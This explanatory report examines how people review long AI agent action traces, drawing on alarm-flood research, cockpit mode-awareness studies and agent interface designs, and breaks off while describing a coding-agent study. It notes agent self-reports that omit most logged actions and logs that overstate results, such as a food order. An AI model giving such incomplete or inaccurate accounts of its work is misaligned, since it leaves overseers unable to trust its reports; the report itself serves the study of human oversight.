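# Human review of long automated action traces: how much detail to show and how much people can take in

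## What a reviewer of an agent's actions has to do

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task by opening files, running commands, filling in web forms and taking other actions on a computer. A person gives it an instruction, and the agent works for a few minutes or a few hours while the software around the model records each step in an action trace. A reviewer is anyone who reads the trace, during the run or afterwards, to judge whether the agent did the work properly.

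Plant operators and airline pilots have done similar work for decades, supervising machines that act by themselves and report in short pieces of text. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described how, ironically, more capable automation leaves its supervisors less ready to step in when it matters, because their skills and grasp of the situation decay. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this irony now applies to people who oversee AI agents.

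Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, uses four conditions. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous user input and pursue a high-level goal, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls of its own. It must also have write access to a computer, so that it can change things, and cope with under-specified instructions across related tasks. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format and the surrounding software executes, such as running a command or opening a page. Of the four conditions, write access is the main reason review matters, because an agent can delete a file itself, while a chatbot's bad answer often does harm only after somebody acts on it.

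### What a trace contains

A trace starts with the user's instruction, often followed by a stated plan. A long run of steps comes next, with the agent's commentary scattered between them. The trace ends with a self-report, a closing message in which the agent describes its own work. A step is one entry, usually one tool call and its result. OpenTelemetry, a project that sets common formats for software logs, defines separate fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments (the exact parameters the agent supplied) and result.

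Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, separate the parts of a trace that the agent writes, its stated plan and self-report, from the log of executed tool calls. The scaffold, meaning the software that runs the model and its tools, records that log as the calls happen. A reviewer can therefore check the plan and self-report against a record the agent did not write. This matters because self-reports mention only a small share of the logged actions.

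A reviewer may find two different plans in the same session, because some agents fill in a structured task list and also describe their intentions in prose. In the 535 coding sessions that had both, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the two agreed weakly, with an average overlap score (F1) of 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task list usually comes early and follows the wording of the request. Prose plans tend to come later, after the agent has read some code, and cover only the next few moves. Only 670 of the 5,851 sessions in their sample contained any recorded reasoning, and the typical entry was 40 characters long, which suggests that these entries are summaries.

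Traces are long, with a median of 59 tool calls per session in that sample. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the public collection from which the sample came, has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls, an average of roughly 110 per session. More than 45% of the calls are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. File reads, edits and text searches make up much of the rest. Agents typically read and search before they modify files, so a reviewer who starts at the top and tires early will have spent their effort on the least consequential part. Traces can also be nested. In 48% of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent handed at least one task to a subagent, which leaves its own transcript. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 sessions from code editors and command-line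 tools, which also interleave prompts, responses and tool calls.

Many users never get a trace of this kind. Staufer and colleagues reviewed public documentation, without testing the products, and found that 10 of the 30 products provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Another 6 show summarised reasoning without the detailed tool calls, and 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hits a usage limit. For many business products, the documentation is unclear about whether anyone can monitor an individual run.

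### Who reads traces, and what they have to judge

The most common reader of a trace is probably the user who asked for the work and has to accept it or send it back. Developers read traces to find out why their agent keeps failing at something. Evaluators read them to score runs. Baumann and colleagues, for instance, had two people rate the success of each of 100 sessions on a scale from 0 to 100. After an agent has done damage, investigators read the trace to reconstruct how it happened.

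Different reviewers of a trace may need to determine whether the result is right, whether each action was permitted, or what went wrong and at which step. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. An agent may produce a correct sales report after opening personnel files it was not permitted to open, or report a wrong total while staying within its permissions at every step.

To judge the result, the reviewer needs to see the instruction and the finished work, and often has to look outside the trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart in the browser held two. A log of tool calls can show what the agent attempted, but the reviewer may need a separate check to find out whether it worked.

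To judge whether an agent stayed within its permissions, a reviewer has to consider each action, because one forbidden step among hundreds is a violation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 logged actions for commands that are hard to reverse, such as recursive deletions, and only 1,148 (0.3%) matched. Such a search misses actions that may be forbidden even though they destroy nothing, such as reading a confidential file.

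To diagnose a failure, the reviewer has to find the earliest step that went wrong, because every later step may be a sensible response to a false premise. Developers and investigators spend most of their time on this. Users mostly care about the result, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out that they also have to approve actions, assess accuracy and judge whether steps are appropriate while trying to get their own work done.

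### One step at three levels of detail

How much a reviewer can judge depends on the level of detail, that is, on how much of each step the display shows. The following example is invented. A company tells its agent to archive all invoices more than two years old. The agent runs one command, and the full entry looks like this:

```
tool:     shell
command:  find invoices -name "*.pdf" -mtime +730 -exec mv -v {} archive/ \;
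result:   renamed 'invoices/0017.pdf' -> 'archive/0017.pdf'
          renamed 'invoices/0023.pdf' -> 'archive/0023.pdf'
          (210 more lines)
```

As a single line, the same step reads "archived 212 files". In a summary of the run it becomes "old invoices archived".

The command is wrong. The condition `-mtime +730` selects files last modified more than 730 days ago, regardless of the date on the invoice. If a clerk rescanned a five-year-old invoice last spring, its file is recent and the command skips it. The 212 archived files may all belong in the archive, but the command left behind others that should have moved too. This is a silent defect, an error in finished work that no failed test or error message reveals.

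Only the full entry shows the error. The one-line version has the right count and the summary has the right topic, but neither mentions a date. Even the full entry helps only a reader who knows what `-mtime` means, remembers the wording of the instruction, and does not skim past the eleven relevant characters before 212 lines of output. A reviewer who checks only permissions would pass the run, because the company had authorised the agent to move invoices into the archive.

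### Alarm lists, flight displays and agent traces

An operator in the control room of a refinery or power station supervises the process from a console, where one screen shows a list of alarms. Engineers have set a limit for each important measurement, such as the pressure in a vessel or the flow through a pump. When a reading crosses its limit, a line appears on the list with the time, the equipment tag, a short description and a priority. The operator acknowledges the alarm and carries out the response assigned to it. A single disturbance can push many readings over their limits at once and cause an alarm flood, a period in which alarms reach one operator faster than a standard rate, commonly 10 in 10 minutes.

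A flight deck has a much smaller text display for a similar purpose. The autopilot and automatic throttle work in modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent, and the aircraft behaves differently in each. A strip on the main flight display shows the active modes in a few capital letters, which is called mode annunciation. When a mode changes, whether the pilot changed it or it changed automatically, the text changes too, and many aircraft draw a box around the new text for some seconds. The strip keeps no history, so a pilot who missed a change can see the current mode but not how the aircraft got into it.

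| | Control-room alarm list | Flight-deck mode display | Agent trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | High; a condition can worsen within minutes | High, above all near the ground | Low after a run; higher during one |
| Who designed the messages | Engineers, alarm by alarm | The aircraft's manufacturer | Developers set the log's format; the agent writes the plan, commentary and self-report |
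| Fixed meanings | Yes, one alarm for one condition | Yes, a small set of mode names | For commands; not for sentences about them |
| Does the reader know normal behaviour? | Usually; it is the same plant every shift | Usually, from training and earlier flights | Often not; the route varies from run to run |
| Can actions be undone? | Sometimes; a release of gas cannot | Mode choices can; lost height may not be recoverable in time | Often for files with backups; not for payments or sent messages |

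The reviewer of a finished run has more time than either of the others and can stop, search and reread. This advantage shrinks during a run because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note, agents produce intermediate material faster than people can meaningfully review it.

The largest difference between a plant or cockpit alarm and an entry in an agent's trace is who writes it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that theories of trust in automation assume the operator's information comes from a display somebody designed. An agent describes its own actions, so the reviewer has to allow for how it words them. A faulty sensor can raise a false alarm, but the alarm's wording is fixed. Fixed meanings also make alarms faster to read. Someone who has seen the same low-flow alarm fifty times can act on recognition, whereas "cleaned up the configuration" could stand for a dozen different commands, and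 the reader has to open the entry to learn which. Findings from plants and cockpits about the limits of human attention should therefore transfer better than figures from those settings for how many entries a person can handle.

### The layout of a current agent interface

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, has most of the parts that a reviewer now sees in agent products. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a screen with a list of sessions at the far left, each marked to show whether it needs the user's input. The open session fills the rest of the screen, with text updates and a box for typing in one half and the browser that the agent controls in the other.

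A task begins with a plan in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before anything runs. A progress bar then counts completed plan steps. Each plan step has a banner containing all its actions, so one plan step may cover many steps of the trace. When the agent completes a plan step, the interface collapses its actions into a summary to avoid overcrowding the screen. An icon beside each action opens the matching screenshot. The run ends with a final answer and any files the agent produced. A user who doubts the answer can reopen the actions or ask follow-up questions.

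Requests for approval interrupt this sequence. The developers labelled each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a request, and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a second language model decides whether to ask for approval. Users can also require approval for every action, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

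A reviewer uses the approval requests to decide whether to permit an action, the final answer to judge the result, and the banners and screenshots to diagnose problems. If the agent with the invoices had worked in this interface, a reviewer returning after the run would have seen the final answer and a folded banner first, with the faulty command somewhere underneath. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, whose participants missed small but consequential errors with this display, write that a list detailed enough to expose errors is too long to read comfortably, but a summary of the process can hide them.

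The successor, MagenticLite, keeps the visible actions, the option to take control and the approval requests. A screenshot of the redesigned interface in Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5* (2026) shows terse log entries such as "Used web browser" and "Memorized a fact". At the bottom there is a notice for users to monitor the agent's work and intervene if necessary.

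## How fast a person can work through events

To monitor an agent while it runs, a person has to check steps at least as fast as the agent takes them. Experiments that timed control-room operators working through alarms give a rough idea of how many events one person can handle. An alarm usually takes more work than a step in a trace, because the operator has to fix something as well as understand it. But operators and reviewers both fall behind when events arrive faster than they can handle them.

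### Handling one alarm

An operator first has to notice the alarm, usually from a sound or a flashing line on the alarm list. They then read the line, find the equipment on the plant displays, work out why the reading crossed its limit, and act. Hollifield, in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates*, adds that the operator must then watch the process to confirm that the action worked. Some of these steps can overlap when several alarms arrive together, since an operator can watch one tank settle while diagnosing the next problem.

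Some alarms take much longer to diagnose than others. Hollifield describes a high-level alarm on a tank with three inlets and three outlets. Too much liquid may be coming in through one or more inlets, or too little may be leaving, so the operator has to compare the trends of all six flows with what they should be at that moment. An operator might handle only a few such alarms in an hour. If the alarm is that pump 412 has stopped, the operator restarts the pump or starts the spare, and can handle several such alarms in 10 minutes.

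Skilled operators also take no action on many alarms. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton, Harrison and colleagues) cites a 1972 study in which seven alarms came up at once, and the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them and often used only one. It also cites a study of a fertiliser plant where only 7% of alarms led to any action. An average handling time therefore mixes quick dismissals with long investigations.

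### How a backlog grows

When alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, the surplus waits:

backlog = (arrival rate − handling rate) × time

The best figures on how fast people work through events come from an experiment at Louisiana State University with professional pipeline and refinery operators. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, by the consultant David Strobhar and the experiment's leader, Craig Harvey, gives the average times. Operators took about 19 seconds per alarm when 15 arrived in 10 minutes, the lowest rate, and almost 26 seconds when 30 arrived in 10 minutes, the highest. At 26 seconds each, a person handles about 23 alarms in 10 minutes, so if 30 arrive, about 7 are left waiting. After an hour at that rate, the backlog is about 42 alarms, which would take another 18 minutes to clear even if no new ones arrived.

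At 19 seconds per alarm, the same operators could have handled 31 alarms in 10 minutes, just enough to keep up with the 30 that arrived. The queue formed because they slowed down, which Strobhar and Harvey attribute to the extra time operators needed to assess new alarms at the highest rate. A handling rate measured on a quiet shift therefore overstates what the same person can do during an alarm flood.

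The calculation is approximate. If the experimenters timed each response from the moment the alarm appeared, the 26 seconds include some waiting, and the true backlog was smaller. The formula also assumes that alarms arrive evenly, but real alarms come in bunches, so an operator who is fast enough over the whole hour can still be behind for much of it. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times both vary at random, an operator who receives 20 alarms per 10 minutes and can handle 23 has five or six waiting on average.

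### The Louisiana State experiments

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators, equipment vendors and academics, paid for the experiments because the industry's alarm limits were based on little research. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) reports the first experiment, in which 39 student volunteers each worked through ten scenarios on a liquid-pipeline simulator. The scenarios combined five rates (1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes) with two kinds of list. The chronological list showed alarms in order of arrival, with colours for priority, and the categorical list grouped them by priority. The experimenters measured how long participants took to acknowledge each alarm and to respond to it, and whether the response was correct.

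Performance was flat from 1 to 10 alarms in 10 minutes and dropped sharply at 20. At that rate, the students limited the drop for urgent alarms by letting low-priority ones wait. According to Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), performance at 20 alarms was about 40% better with the grouped list than with the chronological one. The drop could begin anywhere between 10 and 20 alarms, since the experimenters tested no rates in between. Each run lasted only 10 minutes, and a third of the alarms were high priority, far more than on a well-designed console.

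*Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) describes the follow-up with 25 professional operators from pipelines and refineries. They ran six one-hour scenarios at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms in 10 minutes, with a more realistic mix of 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low priority. Their response times differed significantly between 25 and 30 alarms, also where Strobhar and Harvey report that a queue began to build. Like the students, the professionals kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

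Grouping gave the professionals no statistically significant advantage, although their average times were shorter with it and 80% of them preferred it. An advantage would have been hard to detect, because the operators saw only the chronological list at 15 alarms and only the grouped list at 30, so the two could be compared directly only at 20 and 25. The increase from 19 to 26 seconds therefore also reflects a change of display. If grouping does help a little, the increase would have been larger with the chronological list throughout.

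Strobhar and Harvey suggest two reasons why the students gained more from grouping: the professionals may have needed less help, or the mix of alarms may have mattered. Grouping is most useful when several urgent alarms would otherwise be scattered among routine ones. At 30 alarms in 10 minutes, with 5% of them high priority, the professionals would have seen only one or two of these, while the students saw about three at a rate of 10 and nearly seven at a rate of 20. The second experiment changed both the people and the mix, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

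The professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. At 10 alarms in 10 minutes, the two groups performed about the same, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A test at only the lower rate would not have shown the benefit of their experience.

*Effect of different alarm interfaces on controller response* (Datta, 2014), a third Louisiana State experiment, tested chronological, grouped and revised grouped displays with 31 participants, at 10 and 20 alarms in 10 minutes. The revised grouped display gave the best acknowledgement time, response time and accuracy. Two of the three experiments therefore favour some form of grouping, and the one with professionals weakly supports it too.

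### Does the rate matter, or the share of alarms that count?

When engineers remove irrelevant alarms from a list, a larger share of the remaining alarms deserves attention, and alarms also arrive less often. Stanton and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

The experiment had 45 participants in nine groups of five. Each participant watched a scrolling list of messages from a real power station, such as "TURBINE CONTROL OIL PS FAULTY", and clicked a button to classify each one as one of four targets or as a non-target. Depending on the group, messages arrived every 1, 4 or 8 seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. When participants had time between messages, they judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched, a task that stood in for the background work of watching a power station.

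The message rate significantly affected how well people detected targets (F(2,36) = 3.387, p < 0.05). They did worse when a message came every second than when one came every 4 or 8 seconds, and the two slower rates did not differ significantly. Neither the share of targets (F(2,36) = 0.769) nor its interaction with the rate had a significant effect.

One message every 4 seconds is 150 in 10 minutes, far more than the Louisiana State operators ever faced. The participants coped because they only had to recognise messages, not find the equipment, work out a cause or correct anything. Stanton and colleagues also cite a more realistic simulation whose experimenters judged the same rate, 15 messages a minute, comfortable for control-room operators with no other tasks. The professionals needed 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, probably only a few of them for recognition and most of the rest for diagnosis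 and action.

The finding about the share of targets is less certain than the finding about rate. With five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only shares from 2% to 10%, and one bad step among several hundred in an agent trace is a much smaller share.

### Where the alarm limits come from

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. It has separate scales for the long-run average alarm rate and for the number of alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reproduces both scales.

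| EEMUA 191's judgement | Average in steady operation, per 10 minutes | First 10 minutes after a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or manageable | Under 1 very likely acceptable; 1 to 2 manageable | Under 10, unless several alarms need a complex response |
| Too demanding | 5 to 10 | 20 to 100, "hard to cope with" |
| Unacceptable | Over 10 | Over 100; operators will very likely stop using the alarm system |

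The International Society of Automation's 2009 alarm standard, ISA-18.2, gives similar figures of one or two alarms per 10 minutes in steady operation and fewer than 10 in any 10-minute period. Hollifield, who sits on the standard's committee, equates one alarm per 10 minutes with about 150 a day, which he considers likely acceptable, and two with about 300, which he considers the most an operator can manage. He says operators can handle 10 in 10 minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

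Strobhar told Automation World that EEMUA's numbers were based mainly on consensus estimates, and that ISA-18.2 essentially reused them. In 2004, five years after EEMUA published its limit for upsets, Reising and two colleagues offered a justification for it. They analysed videos of operators responding to upsets in a training simulator, timed each kind of behaviour, and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Earlier research on mental workload had advised against keeping people busy for more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about a minute per alarm, or 10 alarms in 10 minutes.

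That estimate is about twice the time the Louisiana State professionals needed. Operators in a simulated plant upset have to run the process and answer alarms, whereas the pipeline experiments left out other duties to find an upper limit. The alarms may also have differed in difficulty. The estimate supports 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a reasonable rule of thumb, but the same calculation would give a different limit with simpler alarms or a better display.

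People connected with the experiments have drawn different conclusions from them. In Hand's *How to Build a Better Operator* (2012), Strobhar calls 10 alarms in 10 minutes very conservative and suggests that 20 to 25 might be possible with better operators and displays. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015), Harvey, Uhack and Bégat recommend no more than one alarm a minute, with a grouped display. Strobhar was considering the professionals' results, while Harvey and his co-authors were reporting an experiment in which performance broke down at 20. The lower limit is safer for a real console, because an operator there must also make phone calls, adjust equipment and monitor the rest of the plant.

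Strobhar has also said that the students' steady performance up to 10 alarms seems to contradict EEMUA's "very likely to be unacceptable" rating for that rate. But that rating is for an average that continues hour after hour, and the students worked for only 10 minutes at a time. EEMUA treats nearly 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after an upset as manageable.

Real consoles often exceed the limits. Reising and Montgomery collected 90 monthly data sets from 37 consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The average rate was 2.3 alarms per 10 minutes and the median was 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one, and about another quarter fell between one and two. An earlier survey by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had found an average of about five. The later figures may make the industry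 look better than it is, because companies were more likely to have data ready for their better consoles. However, the averages cover start-ups and emergencies as well as steady operation, which raises them.

Peak rates were much higher. Thirty-five of the 37 consoles had 10-minute periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and 24 had at least one with more than 100. At 26 seconds each, 100 alarms would take one person 43 minutes. The other two consoles never exceeded 20, but Reising and Montgomery could not tell whether those consoles had better alarm systems or had not had a serious upset during the survey.

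A low average can hide floods like these. Hollifield describes a console that averaged 0.96 alarms per 10 minutes over a week, well within the limit. Two floods that week brought 118 alarms in 40 minutes and 134 in 30 minutes. If the operator could handle 10 alarms every 10 minutes, the floods exceeded that capacity by 182 alarms. Hollifield, whose employer sells alarm-management services, counts all 182 as likely missed. This is a simplification, because some would have waited harmlessly and others would have cleared by themselves.

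### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor while the operators believed the valve was closed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. A computer printed the alarms on paper, but the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind. It also jammed, and information was permanently lost.

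The backlog formula also applies to a printer. A printer that runs at half the speed of the incoming alarms falls 30 minutes further behind every hour. Anyone reading the printout at Three Mile Island could be seeing old alarms from a plant whose condition had since changed completely. A faster printer would have kept the record current, but the operators would still have had too much to read. Stanton and colleagues give a range of 50 to 300 alarms a minute for a major nuclear incident such as this one, although their source is a personal communication. Even at 50 a minute, one person who needs 26 seconds per alarm would fall behind by more than 47 alarms every minute.

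Staff at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the explosion there on 24 July 1994, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. HSE says two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. At 26 seconds per alarm, they could have handled about 51, leaving more than 220 unhandled.

Alarm overload was one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open, screens that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. These problems made one another worse. Operators who cannot see the whole process on one screen depend more on the alarm list to work out what is wrong, and at Milford Haven the list moved too fast to help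 them. A later HSE research report, described in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, found the same alarm problems across industry and concluded that companies could prevent them.

### From alarms to traces

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of reading speed. At that speed, a 100,000-word trace takes about seven hours to read without a break.

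Checking the trace would take longer. Brysbaert's figure is for ordinary prose, in which a reader can half-predict the next word. Traces are full of commands, file paths and error messages, where one character can change the meaning. Reading the invoice command takes a moment, but comparing it with the instruction takes longer, and so does any check outside the trace. A better estimate adds this work to the reading:

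review time = (words ÷ reading speed) + (steps × checking time per step)

If the trace has 500 steps and each needs an extra half-minute of checking on average, the review takes 250 minutes longer, for a total of more than 11 hours. The half-minute is an assumption, and the actual time would vary as widely as diagnosis times do for alarms. A reviewer can save a lot of time by skipping bulk output, such as the 212 lines of renamed invoices, but has to decide what is safe to skip.

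An alarm limit cannot fill this gap, because it estimates how many problems an operator can deal with before some of them get worse. HSE advises companies to set alarm levels so that operators can finish their response before the condition escalates, and HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, lists enough time to act among an operator's needs. The steps in a finished trace have already happened, so a reviewer can usually look at the 200th step later without changing its consequences, unless the agent's mistake is still doing damage, for instance through a payment that someone could still stop.

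Stanton and colleagues similarly argue that the rate at which alarms appear is unlikely to matter much when operators have enough opportunity to review the information and explore what to do. For a finished run, then, the total amount of checking matters more than how quickly the agent produced the steps. If each step took as long to check as an alarm took the Louisiana State professionals to handle, a session of 110 tool calls, roughly the average in *SWE-chat*, would take between 35 and 48 minutes to review. This is a rough extrapolation, not a measured reviewing speed, because the entries in a trace are more varied and less familiar than alarms.

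The backlog formula also applies during a run. If an agent takes a step every 10 seconds and a reviewer needs 26 seconds to check one, the reviewer checks 23 of the 60 steps the agent takes in 10 minutes. After half an hour, the reviewer is 111 steps behind and is reading about a step the agent took more than 18 minutes ago. If that step was a mistake, the agent has had all that time to build on it.

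Approval requests prevent this kind of backlog because the agent waits for an answer before it continues. The agent is idle until then, which gives the user a reason to answer quickly. Someone who supervises several agents can still have a queue of requests.

Finished traces can also pile up, though more slowly. A person who reads for seven hours a day can finish one 100,000-word trace a day. If two arrive each working day, the backlog grows by one a day and reaches 20 after four weeks. Even with no deadlines, the reviewer will never catch up without reading less of each trace.

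## What people notice and miss when automation acts

A reviewer with time to look at every step can still miss the one that went wrong. They may never look at it, may read it while thinking about something else, or may read it correctly without realising what it implies. Aviation researchers have studied these failures closely because accident investigators kept finding them. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, cites a 1994 statement by the US National Transportation Safety Board that more than 80% of accidents resulted from inadequate monitoring. The International Civil Aviation Organization reached a similar conclusion about half of 24 accidents in which crews had flown a controllable aircraft into the ground. Investigators make these judgements knowing which display mattered, so the figures are a poor guide to how noticeable the crucial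 reading was at the time.

Sarter adopts a definition of monitoring from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority that includes comparing what the instruments show with what they should show. Under this definition, a pilot who watches the altitude without knowing what it should be isn't monitoring it.

### Where people look

Christopher Wickens, an engineering psychologist, developed a model of where people direct their attention when several things compete for it. He called it SEEV, after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. A common version is:

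P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the tendency to attend to a place, A. Salience (S) is how much the place stands out, as a flashing box does. Effort (EF) is how much work it takes to look there, such as turning the head or clicking. Expectancy (EX) is how often the viewer expects to find something new there, and value (V) is how much that information matters to the task. The lowercase letters are weights that set how much each factor counts. Some versions multiply expectancy and value instead of adding them, which changes the totals but not the direction of each effect. The result is a score for comparing places, and it becomes a probability only after scaling.

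Suppose the agent that archived the invoices took 300 steps, and the faulty command was step 140, collapsed under a banner. The invented scores below use a scale from 0 to 3, and every weight is 1.

| Place on the screen | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The closing self-report | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| A failed command in red, which the agent then retried successfully | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
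| Step 140, the faulty command | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 141, a correct command | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The harmless failure attracts far more attention than step 140, the harmful success. Step 140 also scores no higher than the correct step after it, because the reader has to judge its value before opening it. Its value would be 3 if they knew the command had left old invoices behind, but they are reading the trace to find that out. Each correct step they read first also gives them less reason to expect a problem in the next one. If expectancy falls to 0, step 140's total drops to −1 and the reader is even less likely to open it.

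The share of targets made no significant difference in the power-station experiment by Stanton and colleagues. This is weak evidence against this last point, because participants had to classify every message, so low expectations could not lead them to skip any. A reviewer who reads every line in order is in the same position. SEEV applies to someone who skims and has to choose where to pause, and it predicts only where they will look, not whether they will understand what they see.

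### Twenty pilots in a 747 simulator

Wickens, Nadine Sarter and Randall Mumaw studied both what airline pilots looked at and what they understood, and reported the results in 2001 and more fully in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk given when the team had just begun its analysis, describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter played the other pilot, and air traffic instructions came from another location. The team recorded where the pilots looked, and afterwards tested what they knew about how the automation worked.

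The team wanted to know why monitoring fails. Better scanning habits might help if pilots looked in the wrong places, but pilots who looked in the right places without knowing what to expect from the automation would need to understand the system better.

This is difficult partly because pilots choose a mode on one panel but have to look at the main flight display to confirm that it is active. The flight plan gave the pilots several reasons to check. A late runway change deleted their take-off speeds, and air traffic control later took them off the programmed route, so they had to restore the navigation modes themselves. At three points, the experimenters artificially changed a mode label on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. Two of the changes were to the pitch mode, which governs climb and descent, and one was to the automatic throttle.

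The pilots looked at basic flight values such as speed and altitude much more than at the mode annunciations. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes. A plausible reason, based on SEEV, is that altitude and speed change constantly and show whether the flight is going well, whereas a mode annunciation may stay the same for a long time. Watching mostly the flight values is a sensible strategy, but it fails when a mode has changed and those values don't yet show it.

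Pilots can look at an annunciation without understanding it. In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe a test in which the aircraft was cruising in a mode labelled VNAV ALT. In this mode it would stay level when it reached the point where it should begin to descend, so the pilot had to change the mode to VNAV PTH to descend on time. Four of the 20 pilots ensured they were in the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine had looked directly at the VNAV ALT annunciation but did not act on it.

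Training pilots to look at the display more often could therefore have helped at most seven of the 16 who failed. The other nine needed to notice which version of VNAV was active, or to know what it would do. The two labels share their first four letters, so a pilot glancing at the display could easily have read only "VNAV". But many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why, which suggests that some had read the label correctly but did not know what it meant. Mumaw and Billman consider both explanations possible.

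The artificial annunciations also drew little response, and very few of the pilots who looked at them made a correction. These cases are harder to interpret than the missed descent in the VNAV ALT test, where inaction had a consequence that nobody wanted. If a label changes while the aircraft carries on as before, a pilot might notice and reasonably decide to leave it alone.

A simulator study at MIT suggests that pilots often notice a wrong mode's effect on the flight too late. In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett asked 12 airline pilots to fly landing approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered a different mode, which holds a rate of descent, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 did not detect the high rate of descent until the aircraft was well off the intended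 path, although their instruments showed the descent as well as the mode.

A second observer helps less than expected. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the gaze of 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that, with the autopilot on, both pilots shifted their attention in the same way. Each pilot therefore tended to overlook what the other overlooked. Two people who skim the same agent trace on the same screen may also miss the same things, since the layout draws both to the agent's self-report and the red text.

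People can also look straight at something and not see it. In an experiment that Mumaw and Billman recount, viewers followed one element of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. The crew of Spanair flight 5022 visually checked the wing flaps before take-off and did not see that the setting was wrong. Mind-wandering has a similar effect, since a pilot can look at a display while thinking about something else. Performance on tasks that require sustained attention can decline within 15 minutes, and reading a long trace takes much longer than that.

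### Handing over more of the work

Experiments outside the cockpit suggest that people cope worse with a failure when the automation has been doing more for them. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. At the lower end, a system gathers or analyses information, and at the upper end it also chooses and carries out actions. The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better results while the system worked (0.51) and worse results when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People's awareness of the situation also tended to decline as automation increased (−0.29), though four of the 11 experiments that measured it found no effect and two found the opposite.

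Performance after a breakdown fell much more steeply (−0.90) in the experiments where the extra automation went from only analysing information to choosing the action. This comparison was made after the fact on few experiments, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The proposed explanation is that people stay aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. Somebody who writes the invoice command by hand has to decide how to measure "more than two years old", and may realise that a file's date differs from an invoice's. When an agent writes the command, the reviewer never has to make that decision. However, checking a finished run is a different task from taking over a broken system, and most of these experiments used students.

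### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The most direct evidence on how people check an agent's work comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026). In the study, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python used a coding agent on six short tasks, such as totalling the charges on members' accounts. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, introduced a silent defect in two, and produced code that failed visibly in two. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, a watch took physiological measurements, and the software logged what they did. After each task, participants rated their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked.

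In every task, participants could submit their code only after it passed automatic checks. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functions and could miss errors.

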